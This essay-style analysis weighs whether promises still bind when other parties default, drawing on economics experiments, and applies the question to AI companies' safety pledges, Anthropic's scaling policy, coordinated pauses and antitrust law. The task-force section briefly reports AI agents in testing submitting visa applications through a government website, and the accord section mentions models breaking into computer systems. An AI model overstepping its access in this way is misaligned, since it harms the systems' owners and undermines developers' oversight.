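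Half of the recipients then changed partners. The choosers knew about the switch and could read what the new recipient's old partner had promised, but the recipients did not know, so a recipient who had received a promise would expect a roll from either chooser. Choosers who had promised to roll did so in 73 per cent of cases when they faced the person they had promised, but in only 54 per cent when they faced a new recipient whom someone else had promised a roll. They thought that both kinds of recipient expected about the same of them. When the new recipient had received no promise, 52 per cent rolled, so other people's promises seem to have made almost no difference.

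Vanberg's result fits the common view that people who make a promise owe it to the recipient to keep it, but not an explanation based only on the recipient's expectations. However, in most pairs both students made a promise, so they may often have been keeping an agreement rather than a one-sided promise.

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, tried the same switch with one-way promises. Their 226 students in Rome learned their roles at the start of each round, before any communication. One student could send a message, and the other then decided whether to trust the sender with the choice or take a small safe payment. Senders who had promised rolled in 74 per cent of cases for the person they had promised, 70 per cent for someone who had a promise from another sender, and 59 per cent for someone who had no promise. The difference between the first two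 rates could easily be chance. This time the other person's expectations affected whether senders rolled, regardless of whose promise had created them.

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the students in Jena had in effect made a deal, "I'll promise to Roll if you promise to Roll", and that people care about honouring such deals in a way they do not care about honouring one-sided promises. If so, people's motives reflect Gilbert's distinction between an agreement and a promise. But the two experiments also differed in the game, the messages and the country, any of which could explain the result.

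The Rome and Jena experiments also differ in whether the other person acted, which matters for mutual commitments. In Rome, the sender chose only after the other person had taken a risk by trusting him. This is close to the first case, where the other party has done its part, except that the other person in Rome had not promised to take the risk. In Jena, the recipient never acted, and so could neither comply nor default.

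Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, found both motives in one study of a hypothetical purchase. They asked 783 people online to imagine that they had told a seller they would buy something from her for $100 and then found it elsewhere for $85. Some read that they had promised to buy, and others that they had said they planned to buy but could not promise to. The seller believed that they would certainly buy, that they would certainly not, or that the chances were even. Each person read one version and rated how likely they were to buy from the cheaper seller.

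People said they were more likely to buy from the first seller if they had promised to, even if she was certain they wouldn't. They were also more likely to buy from her the more she expected it, even without a promise, and her expectations had a larger effect if they had promised. So people seem to recognise a reason to keep a promise even when nobody believes it, which Owens and Shiffrin can explain more easily than Scanlon. But the seller was imaginary and people's answers had no consequences for them, which made it easier to say they would keep their promise. The seller also hadn't made any promise that she could break.

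### A return promise, a refusal and a lost message

Testing whether one party's promise depends on the other's requires varying the return promise, which Ederer and Stremitzer (2018) did in *Moral Intuitions of Promise Keeping*, with sessions at the University of California, Los Angeles in 2012. In their main experiment, 74 students played Vanberg's game for eight rounds, with a new partner each time and payoffs in dollars instead of euros. Before learning who would choose, each student sent one of two ready-made messages, either promising to roll or saying he did not promise to. A computer delivered each message with a probability of one half. The chooser then saw whether his own message had arrived and what, if anything, he had received.

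| What a chooser who had promised received | Share who rolled |
|---|---|
| A promise | 49% |
| No message | 45% |
| An explicit refusal to promise | 21% |

The difference between a promise and silence was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), while a refusal differed significantly from both (p = 0.01). Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that choosers did not reward a return promise but punished a refusal. Taken at face value, the results mean that people feel bound by their promises even without a promise in return, but stop feeling bound if the other side declines to make one. On that reading, the old legal rule that neither party is bound unless both are describes how people respond to a refusal, but not how they respond to silence.

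The refusal seems to have lowered the rate of rolling by weakening the choosers' sense of obligation, or their goodwill. The drop can't come from a fear of being exploited, because once the computer has picked the chooser, nothing the recipient intends can affect what the chooser earns. Rolling cost the choosers in Los Angeles the same $4 whatever message they had received. A north crew whose neighbour refuses to sign, by contrast, has a prudential reason to keep fishing, because restraint by one crew may be wasted.

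Random pairing also makes this comparison better than most. People who promise may simply be kinder than those who don't, which makes it hard to tell how promising affects them. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reached that conclusion from an experiment that Di Bartolomeo and colleagues mention. Here, though, students did not choose whether to meet a refuser, so the choosers who received refusals should have been much like those who received promises.

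The result for choosers who received no message is weak evidence that people keep a promise without one in return. These choosers knew that the computer had lost a message, and since 76 per cent of all messages were promises, the lost one was probably a promise. If they behaved like a mixture of the choosers who received a promise and those who received the other message, in the proportions in which the two were sent, we would expect 0.76 × 49 + 0.24 × 21, or about 42 per cent, to roll, and 45 per cent did. The figures are therefore what we would expect if people needed a return promise and assumed that they probably had one. Ederer and Stremitzer similarly describe the choosers as giving their partners the benefit of the doubt. The experiment shows that a promisor doesn't need proof of the other's promise, but not how he would behave if the other side had never had a chance to promise.

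The sample is also small. With 37 choosers in each of eight rounds, we would expect only about 27 decisions in which a chooser who had promised received a refusal, so the 21 per cent probably represents five or six rolls. The students played in groups of ten or more, so the statistical tests had at most seven independent groups to compare. They could easily miss a real difference as small as the one between 49 and 45 per cent.

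It is also unclear what choosers inferred from a refusal. They could have concluded that the condition on their own promise had failed, so they owed nothing. Or they could have taken the refusal as evidence that the other person would not have rolled for them, which would have been a sound inference, since only 8.6 per cent of choosers who had not promised rolled. Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026), in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, cite a comparison of British and Japanese players in which people read a partner's decision to decline a commitment device as a sign of uncooperative intent. On this second reading, a refusal is more like the third case, in which the south crew has sold its fish in advance, than like a missing signature.

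A fifth of the choosers who had promised rolled even after a refusal, more than twice the rate among those who had not promised. Their promises may have kept some force, or these choosers may have been kinder to begin with. Ederer and Stremitzer also asked students how their parents' income compared with that of other students. Those who called their families affluent kept 77 per cent of their promises, and those who called them very poor kept 6 per cent. These groups are small, but the gap suggests that someone who broke a promise may have seen a reason to keep it but needed the $4.

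Over the eight rounds, the share of students who promised rose from 66 to 82 per cent, but choosers did not roll more often. In a second experiment, with 33 students, the chooser never saw the recipient's message, and the rate of promising fell from 61 to 36 per cent. Many students apparently promised in order to influence their partners, as Aumann's argument about cheap talk predicts, and 18 per cent of those in the main experiment wrote that they had hoped for a roll in return.

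The second experiment also let choosers comply in part by giving a quarter, half or three quarters of the full amount. Of those who had promised, 62 per cent gave something, compared with 44 per cent in the main experiment, but those who gave did so in smaller amounts, and the average hardly changed. The share who gave something was 73 per cent when the recipient had received the promise and 53 per cent when the computer had lost it. In the main experiment, the figures were 46 and 41 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. A promise still seems to motivate some people when it never reaches anyone, though perhaps fewer than when it does.

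### Promises along a chain

Casal and colleagues studied what happens when each person's compliance is useful only if others comply. In October 2025, they recruited 3,003 people in the United States for a game in which five players move in a fixed order, and each can take or pass. The first player to take ends the game. That player gets 10 points if first in the order, 20 if second, and so on up to 50 if fifth, while the others get 5 each. If all five pass, each gets 30. The last player loses 20 points by passing, and the fourth loses 10 even if the last player also passes. The first two gain by passing, but only if everyone after them passes too.

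One group played without messages. In a second group, every player except the first had to promise the player before them either to pass or to take. In a third, players could also say nothing, and in a fourth, a promise cost 5 points.

| Messages | Promised to pass | Passed | Chance that all five pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61% | 7.2% |
| Compulsory | 81% | 69% | 14.6% |
| Optional and free | 60% | 64% | 10.4% |
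| Optional, at a cost | 27% | 60% | 7.6% |

Only compulsory messages raised cooperation significantly. Under each of the three rules, between 78 and 82 per cent of players who promised to pass did so. The compulsory rule worked because it led more people to promise. Even so, a rate of four kept promises in five was far too low to hold most chains of five together, and the ten villages' agreement was fragile for the same reason.

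Players responded strongly to what the next player said. Between 75 and 80 per cent passed after the next player promised to pass, about 60 per cent after silence, and 40 per cent or fewer after the next player announced that he would take. An announcement that the next player will take puts a player in something like the third case, but unlike the choosers in Los Angeles, he has a financial reason to respond. If he passes and the next player takes, he gets 5 points instead of whatever he could have taken himself.

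Each promise is also made to the previous player. The third player makes his promise to the second, who has already passed by the time the third must choose. Even if the fourth player plans to take, the second has neither broken a promise to pass nor threatened to. Someone who thinks of promises as owed to particular people should perhaps keep his word to the previous player, whatever the next player intends. Many players evidently did not, although some of those who took had presumably never promised to pass.

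As in Woike and Kanngiesser's study, players underestimated how often others would keep their promises. Those who received a promise to pass put the chance that the other player would keep it at 66 to 70 per cent.

### Partners with a record

Goeschl and Soldà (2023), in *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, let some players know that a partner had already broken a promise. They had in mind the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, under which each government announces emissions cuts that the others cannot enforce. Previous experiments had produced mixed results on whether such pledges work. They cite one from 2021 in which a non-binding pledge to contribute three quarters of one's money worked as well as a binding one, and others that found no benefit.

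In their game, which resembles the bay, three people share a fund of 60 tokens, and each may withdraw up to 20. A token is worth 10 cents to the person who withdraws it, or 5 cents to each of the three if it stays in the fund. If they leave everything, each earns $3, and if they withdraw everything, each earns $2. In each of five rounds, the players first announced how much they would withdraw, then withdrew what they liked, and then saw what the others had done. Before this game, one player in each group had the chance to promise a stranger that he would roll a die in a game like Vanberg's. In some groups, the other two players knew whether he had kept that promise. About 1,800 people took part online, and the main analysis covers roughly 800 of them.

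| The third player's earlier promise | Others' average withdrawal in round 1 | Others' average withdrawal over five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, and the others knew | 10.2 tokens | 11.8 tokens |
| Kept, but the others did not know | 12.3 tokens | 14.2 tokens |
| Broken, and the others knew | 14.6 tokens | 16.5 tokens |
| Broken, but the others did not know | 14.9 tokens | 15.7 tokens |

People who knew that a partner had kept his word took less than people who had a similar partner but did not know it. By the same comparison, knowing that a partner had broken his word made no significant difference. Goeschl and Soldà infer that governments can publicise good records without much fear that bad ones will do harm.

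That inference depends on the choice of comparison group. In the first round, players who didn't know their partner's record had only his pledge to go on, yet they took 14.9 tokens if he had broken his earlier promise and 12.3 if he had kept it. Either the pledges contained clues to the partner's record or the difference was due to chance. Across all the uninformed groups, players took about 13.3 tokens on average. Compared with that average, knowing that the partner had kept his promise lowered withdrawals by about three tokens, and knowing that he had broken it raised them by a little more than one. Only 26 groups had a partner whom the others knew to have broken a promise, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

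A partner who broke a promise to someone else has not breached the current agreement. That record is like the south crew's reputation for cheating. On Hobbes's view, a north crew that knew of this reputation when it signed could not use it as an excuse for breaking the agreement. Although the participants could not choose their partners, they set their own pledges, so they could allow for a partner's bad record before promising anything.

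### When the partner has already defaulted

Few of these designs put a subject who has exchanged promises with someone in front of that person's actual conduct.

| Study | Did the other person promise too? | What had the other person done when the subject chose? |
|---|---|---|
| Woike and Kanngiesser | No | Offered a choice of payments |
| Vanberg | Usually | Nothing, since only one person ever acts |
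| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues | No | Trusted the subject |
| Mischkowski and colleagues | No | Formed an expectation |
| Ederer and Stremitzer | Yes, no or unknown | Nothing, since only one person ever acts |
| Casal and colleagues | No, because promises ran one way | Passed, if he came earlier in the order, or announced a plan, if he came next |
| Goeschl and Soldà | Yes | Kept or broken a promise to someone else, and from round 2 kept or broken pledges to the group |

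These experiments mostly vary whether the other person promised, or what he expected, and not whether he complied. They therefore provide some evidence about commitments that are conditional on signing, but much less about commitments that are conditional on compliance. The choosers in Los Angeles who kept their word after receiving a promise might have broken it if they had learned that the promise they received was false.

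Players in Goeschl and Soldà's groups did break their pledges. Those with a bad record withdrew on average 3.1 tokens more than they had pledged, and those with a good record 1.7 more. Everybody could see these excess withdrawals. Withdrawals rose from round to round, as we would expect if each breach released the other players from their pledges, but they also tend to rise in games of this kind where nobody has pledged anything. Players also made new pledges every round, so someone who had just seen a breach could pledge less instead of breaking his word.

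In an experiment without promises, Kurzban et al. (2001) found that most players would contribute to a common fund at the level of the lowest contributor in their group, or slightly above it. If a mutual promise did not change this, one person who broke it could lead the others to contribute less too.

An experimenter could test whether a mutual promise still affects one party after the other has broken it by having pairs play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, with the second player seeing the first's move. Some pairs would be able to exchange promises beforehand, and others would not. The experimenter would then compare how often the second players in each group comply after the first has defaulted. If those who promised comply no more often than those who could not, the promise no longer affects what they do. If they comply more often, it still has some force, even if most of them default.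 The experimenter would also have to vary the cost of complying. A second player who would lose a dollar by keeping his promise to someone who broke theirs may decide that it isn't worth it, yet still think he owes something. If he complies when it costs him only five cents, he still had a reason to comply at a dollar, but it was too weak.

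## Agreements among AI companies

A second player in such an experiment would risk a dollar, while a company that builds frontier models (the most capable AI models) might risk its place in the market by keeping a promise its rivals had broken. Since 2023, these companies have signed several documents committing them to test their models, guard them against theft or hold back the most dangerous ones. Whether one company's breaking its commitment would release the others depends first on what they signed.

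### Six companies and one page

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document at the White House. It is titled both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI) and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The accord sets out four layers of controls for each company.

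1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems when nobody meant them to.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
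4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run and check the controls, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Any one of the six companies could have done everything on this list even if the other five had refused to sign. In the passages quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and that they are committed to the controls whether or not a law ever requires them. No clause makes one company's duties depend on what another company does. The six undertook the controls even though Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

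One undertaking does need more than one company. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices. If its rivals stayed away, a company would lose its reason to comply, but only because compliance would be impossible.

The rest looks like a set of parallel promises. Gilbert would ask whether the executives expressed readiness to be committed together, or whether each separately committed his own company. They end by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The word "each" favours parallel promises, though the plural verb leaves a little room for the other reading. A joint commitment would also have odd consequences. On Gilbert's 1993 account, one company that never hired an auditor would release the other five from hiring theirs. Google could then dismiss its auditor because Meta had none, and it is hard to believe that anybody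 at the ceremony understood the agreement that way.

An executive might have refused to sign alone for fear of looking weak beside his competitors, but that would not make his duties after signing depend on theirs.

The September page set no dates, so it would have been hard to tell when a company had failed to comply. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies accepted some deadlines when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

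| Undertaking | Deadline | Can one company do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Yes |
| Internal team | 31 December 2026 | Yes |
| External auditor | 31 December 2026 | Yes |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Yes |
| Regular meetings on safety standards | None reported | No |

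These dates let outsiders check whether a company has an auditor, which they could not have done in September. Outsiders can tell less from them about the quality of the audit. A company can meet the deadlines and still hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably judge it against.

### What happens if a signatory defaults

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. It also has no counterpart to Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, so the other signatories have no procedure for responding to a breach. They have little need for one, because any company can stop complying without asking a court to release it.

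Breaking the commitment could still have legal consequences. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, could act against AI companies that break public promises. The law forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long brought cases against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. A company that falsely told customers an outside auditor had checked its controls would mislead them whether or not its rivals had auditors, so any penalty would not depend on what the other companies did.

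The legal consequences are probably modest. In a first case of deception, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop rather than a fine. Because the offence is deception, a company could also reduce its legal risk by announcing that it was dropping its auditor. The law, like Alonso's principle, would then ensure a warning but not the audit.

If the commitment has moral force, the promise seems to be owed mainly to people other than the signatories, who wrote that their controls would give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology. If so, Anthropic cannot release OpenAI from its promise, just as the south crew could not release the north crew from a promise to the third village. If Anthropic broke its own promise, the public would have no less of a complaint against OpenAI for doing the same. On this reading, each company's moral reason to comply comes from its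 own promise to the public, not from the other signatories' promises. Six companies making the same announcement on different days would have had the same reason.

The government may eventually make the question less pressing. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's task force, told an interviewer in October that the government had to turn the companies' commitments into action. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering mandatory reporting of incidents. One of the cases behind this involved AI agents that Anthropic was testing, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. Clayton said that a company whose product breaks into a website is responsible for it, and he did not make that depend on whether the company had signed the accord. The task force has 120 days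 from 4 October to make its recommendations, so they are due by 1 February 2027, the day after the last deadline in the table. If Congress then required audits, the statute rather than the accord would oblige each company to comply, whatever the others did.

### The pause that Anthropic promised by itself

Anthropic had already made a much more demanding promise alone. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their release, if it became able to build them before it could make them safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment in February. In the introduction, the company says it made the earlier commitment "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", and explains why it no longer thinks that sensible.

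The explanation is a collective-action argument that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to build better safeguards while the others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the industry. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

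Anthropic claims that pausing alone might leave everyone worse off, including the public the pause was meant to protect. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't support a claim this strong, because a crew that complied alone in the first game hurt itself but still raised the total payoff. If Anthropic is right, even a company with no interest in profit would face a stag hunt.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the three-part structure that the company built on this argument.

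| Part of the policy | Example | Dependence on other developers |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own plans | Maintain or improve its current protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic expects to carry these out whatever others do |
| Recommendations for the whole industry | Show that even a team with the backing of a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model | Anthropic will promote them but says it cannot commit to following them alone |
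| Commitments related to competitors, in Appendix A | Stay in line with the recommendations | They apply where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same |

The first row is worded as unconditional, but some of its plans are public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. The commitments in the appendix are conditional on Anthropic's confidence that its competitors are complying. Developers may not know what their rivals are doing, because training runs take place inside each developer's own data centres. A competitor could therefore be complying without Anthropic being confident that it was, and the condition would fail although nobody had defaulted. A crew playing Trigger, by contrast, keeps complying until it sees a default.

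If every AI developer promised to pause if all the others did, each could keep its promise by continuing while the others continued. Two conditional promises have the same problem, but here all the developers might also prefer to pause and still lack the confidence to do so. Outside reviewers could help by telling each company what the others were doing. A promise to accept such reviewers might therefore do more to bring about a future pause than a promise to pause if everyone else does.

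Another developer's conduct also affects how much a company has to do under one part of the recommendations. At the highest capability threshold, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to protect a model from the most capable attackers who are not subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another, so each company that joined would reduce the number of attackers the others had to defend against. If a company later left, the others would need more security than before, so its default would add to what they had to do instead of releasing them.

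### Whether a changed promise is a broken one

Critics saw the February revision as making an unconditional promise conditional once keeping it looked likely to hurt the company. The newsletter *Transformer* headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so the company had kept the option of pausing mainly for situations where pausing would hurt it less.

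The most awkward version of the complaint comes from Hobbes, who held that a party may not escape a covenant because of something it already knew when making it. When Anthropic made its promise in September 2023, several companies were building frontier models, none had promised Anthropic that they would pause, and a company that stopped would obviously fall behind those that did not. Anthropic could therefore have foreseen the danger that later led it to change the promise, which was having to pause while less careful developers raced ahead. It also concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

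Anthropic's earlier policies reflect slightly better on the company than its own summary suggests, because they did not make the pause wholly independent of what rivals did. The 2023 version allowed a substantial loosening of the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless push by a rogue state. The October 2024 version went further, saying that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, and that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Version 3.0 made rivals' conduct part of the rule itself, where the earlier versions had treated it as grounds for an exception.

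It also matters whether Anthropic had promised anything to anyone. No rival gave it anything in return for the 2023 policy, so the policy was not a mutual commitment, and no rival could complain that Anthropic had gone back on a bargain. The company says it always meant the policy to be a living document, and it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A commitment that its author can rewrite is more like Sophia's decision to have lunch at Cafe Rosso than like a promise, and on that view Anthropic did not break its word when it changed its mind.

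This defence makes the original commitment worth much less. People might have joined the company, bought its products or argued against regulation because they believed it would pause if it had to. If Anthropic encouraged them to rely on a pause, it owed them at least a clear warning when it changed course, and it arguably gave one by publishing the new policy before any pause had become necessary. If it assured them that it would pause, Principle F requires more than a warning. Anthropic had used the word "commit", which supports the claim that it gave an assurance, but it had also referred to a living document, which supports the weaker claim that it only encouraged reliance.

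None of this shows that a company ought to pause alone if the collective-action argument is sound, because a serious danger to other people can override a binding promise. But the argument needs two assumptions that every developer has an interest in making. The first is that its rivals would continue at much the same speed if it paused. A leading company's pause might instead slow rivals that learn from its products, or give governments a reason to act. The second is that it is more careful than the developers who would overtake it. Several companies can believe this about themselves at once, although they can't all be right. Each would then continue because the others were continuing, sincerely believing that its own progress helped safety.

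### Why rivals matter more to a pause than to an audit

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the speed of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two needed partners. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry had to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

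A pledge to match another company can mean two things. OpenAI may have promised to admit evaluators as Anthropic did, and would then have to keep admitting them even if Anthropic later sent its own away. Or it may have promised to admit them only as long as Anthropic does, and could then stop when Anthropic stopped. On the second reading, the two pledges form Black's mixed pair, in which Anthropic would have to continue even if OpenAI stopped.

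The accord followed seventeen days after the essay. It includes outside auditors, which each company can hire alone. None of its four layers limits how fast anybody may go, although such a limit would have to be joint.

Suppose that hiring an auditor leaves a company half a unit worse off overall, whether or not its rivals hire one. A breach cost of 2 is then more than enough to make hiring one the better choice, even if every rival has defaulted. A pause might leave the company 1 unit worse off if its rivals pause too, because it gives up a chance to get ahead of them, and 6 units worse off if they continue and overtake it. With the same breach cost of 2, it should pause only if it thinks the chance that they will pause is above 80 per cent. The breach cost would have to exceed 6 to make pausing the better choice whatever they did. These numbers are invented, but the contrast between audits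 and pauses doesn't depend on them. Most of the cost of an audit is the auditor's fee, while most of what a company loses by pausing alone is business and influence that its competitors gain.

A rival's default on a pause is also harder to make up for than a late audit. An auditor hired three months late can still examine the same systems, but a company that trains in secret for three months while others hold back gains a lead it can't return. The later the others find out, the larger that lead will be.

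The contrast between promising an audit and promising a pause is not perfectly sharp. Some benefits of an audit depend on rivals, because an accident at one careless company could damage the public's trust in all of them. More important, the signatories of the accord promised to fix the problems their auditors found. If an auditor reports that a new model breaks into computer systems and the company doesn't know how to stop it, the only honest way to fix the problem in time might be to withhold the model from customers for some months. The promise to have an audit then becomes something like a promise to pause, and the company has the same reasons to watch what its rivals do. The accord has no provision for that case, and an auditor's first serious finding would be a better test of the accord than the hiring of six auditors.

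According to IANS, the president said at the signing that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. If the companies believe him, they should expect to lose much more than 6 by pausing alone, which would make restraint harder.

### A proposal to pause together

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described how developers might avoid having to pause alone. Each developer would test its models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and tell the others, who would pause related work. The developers would study the capability, adopt precautions and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds.

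Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause. Pausing could be entirely voluntary, with public pressure as the only sanction. Developers could agree with one another to pause under stated conditions. They could all hire the same auditor and commit to pausing if any of their models failed its tests. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause.

The trigger is the most useful part of the design. Each developer must pause when a model fails a test, not when another developer pauses, so two companies that receive the same bad result can't both wait for the other to stop and claim to have kept their word. This is better than a clause like Anthropic's for starting a pause, although it leaves open what a company should do if a rival ignores the result. The trigger also creates a new problem. A developer whose model fails has to stop and tell its competitors what it found, so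 it may prefer easy tests or avoid finding out whether its model is dangerous. Using a single auditor for all developers removes some of their discretion over testing.

Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme was promising but warned of practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law. Such law exists to prevent agreements similar to this one, in which rivals would hold back their products.

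### When a joint promise is illegal and separate ones are not

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides by itself to delay a model does not violate it, even if its rivals have reached the same decision for similar reasons. The two skippers in the bay could each choose to catch less, but if they were businesses selling fish in America, a private agreement on ten tonnes might well be a crime. Competition law thus discourages companies from making the kind of commitment that would answer the collective-action argument.

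Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. A professional body of American engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that the parties to such an agreement cannot justify it by claiming that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could reply that they wanted to prevent harm to people outside the market, not to raise their prices, and that a short pause after a failed test is much narrower than a ban on discussing fees. A court might accept this, but an executive would be reluctant to risk being put on trial to test it.

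A court can also find an agreement when companies have signed nothing. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a chain of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors to demand, among other things, minimum ticket prices at rival cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely did as he asked, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them, partly because each knew that the plan needed the others' participation and would have risked losing business by joining it alone. An AI company that paused alone would run the same risk. If a company would be foolish to pause unless its rivals did, a simultaneous pause is some evidence that they had an understanding. A court could see the single auditor in Alaga and Schuett's third version as linking the companies in the way the cinema manager linked the distributors.

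Public offers carry some risk too. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts for newspapers, after one of its executives told investors on a conference call the terms on which the company would stop competing on price with its only rival. The offer alone was enough for the FTC to object. An AI executive who announced that his company would delay its next model if two named competitors delayed theirs would be making a similar conditional offer, though for a better purpose. Anthropic took less risk by taking its own step and inviting others to follow, as did OpenAI by matching it with evaluators, since their presence does not obviously reduce what either company sells.

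The president's signature on the accord does not change the law. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price. When prosecuted, they argued that government officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court answered in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that an official's approval gives no immunity unless Congress has provided for it. The regular meetings under the accord are probably legally safe while the companies discuss how to test models, but would become much riskier if they discussed release dates.

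European law leaves somewhat more room. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers who made nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe to agree to stop producing the least efficient ones, because consumers and the environment would benefit. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Under these decisions, rivals may sometimes agree to give up a harmful product, but they may not agree to stop making improvements that people would want. Whether a pause in AI development is more like giving up a wasteful machine or holding back a better one depends on how dangerous the next model is, and the companies and their critics disagree about that.

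In America, companies may lawfully join in asking the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition among them. Six rivals could therefore petition Congress for a mandatory pause that they could not safely agree on in private. The accord's signatories wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn its controls into law, but they did not ask for this, and the controls are the part of the accord that raises the fewest problems under competition law.

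### The record of earlier pledges

Two predecessors of the 2026 accord are old enough for researchers to have checked their results. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and a year later nine more had joined them. The commitments included having outsiders test models for weaknesses before release and protecting the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, so their duration depended on legislators rather than on the other companies.

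Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Their Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A company with excellent security could still score zero if it published nothing about it, and companies have reasons to keep those details private. But with so little disclosed, the public could not have told whether most of the signatories were keeping this promise, and the other signatories may not have known much more.

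The second set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The companies promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, with no exception if a competitor carried on. Anthropic was among the signatories, and its later statement that it can't commit alone to the industry-wide recommendations is at least in tension with this promise. But each company sets its own thresholds under the Seoul text, so it can avoid a formal breach by changing them.

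By March 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded those twelve on 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. The grades measure the quality of the frameworks, and a company could keep its promise to publish a framework by publishing a poor one. The grades are also little evidence of whether a company would follow its own framework when doing so became expensive.

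These figures don't show that signing caused the companies' behavior. Three of the twelve frameworks came from companies that had published one before Seoul: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. Signing can therefore explain at most nine. The companies that agreed to sign may also have been the ones that already cared about safety or feared regulation. Orbell and his colleagues could at least compare people who had promised with people who had not, but Wang and her colleagues scored only companies that had signed.

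The best hint that the commitment had an effect is the timing of publication. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in the first days of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. Companies acting for unrelated reasons would have been less likely to finish in the same fortnight, so the deadline seems to have affected when they published. It is less clear that they were responding to the promise itself rather than to the prospect of questions from journalists and ministers in Paris. xAI's document was also only a draft, which the company said it would revise within three months and did not.

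Eight signatories had published nothing by March, yet nobody seems to have withdrawn a framework in protest. We would expect this if the companies regarded their duties as independent of one another, but also if they had found the frameworks easy to write and useful to show to customers. A company may keep an undemanding promise even when many others break theirs, and publishing a framework is far less demanding than obeying one.

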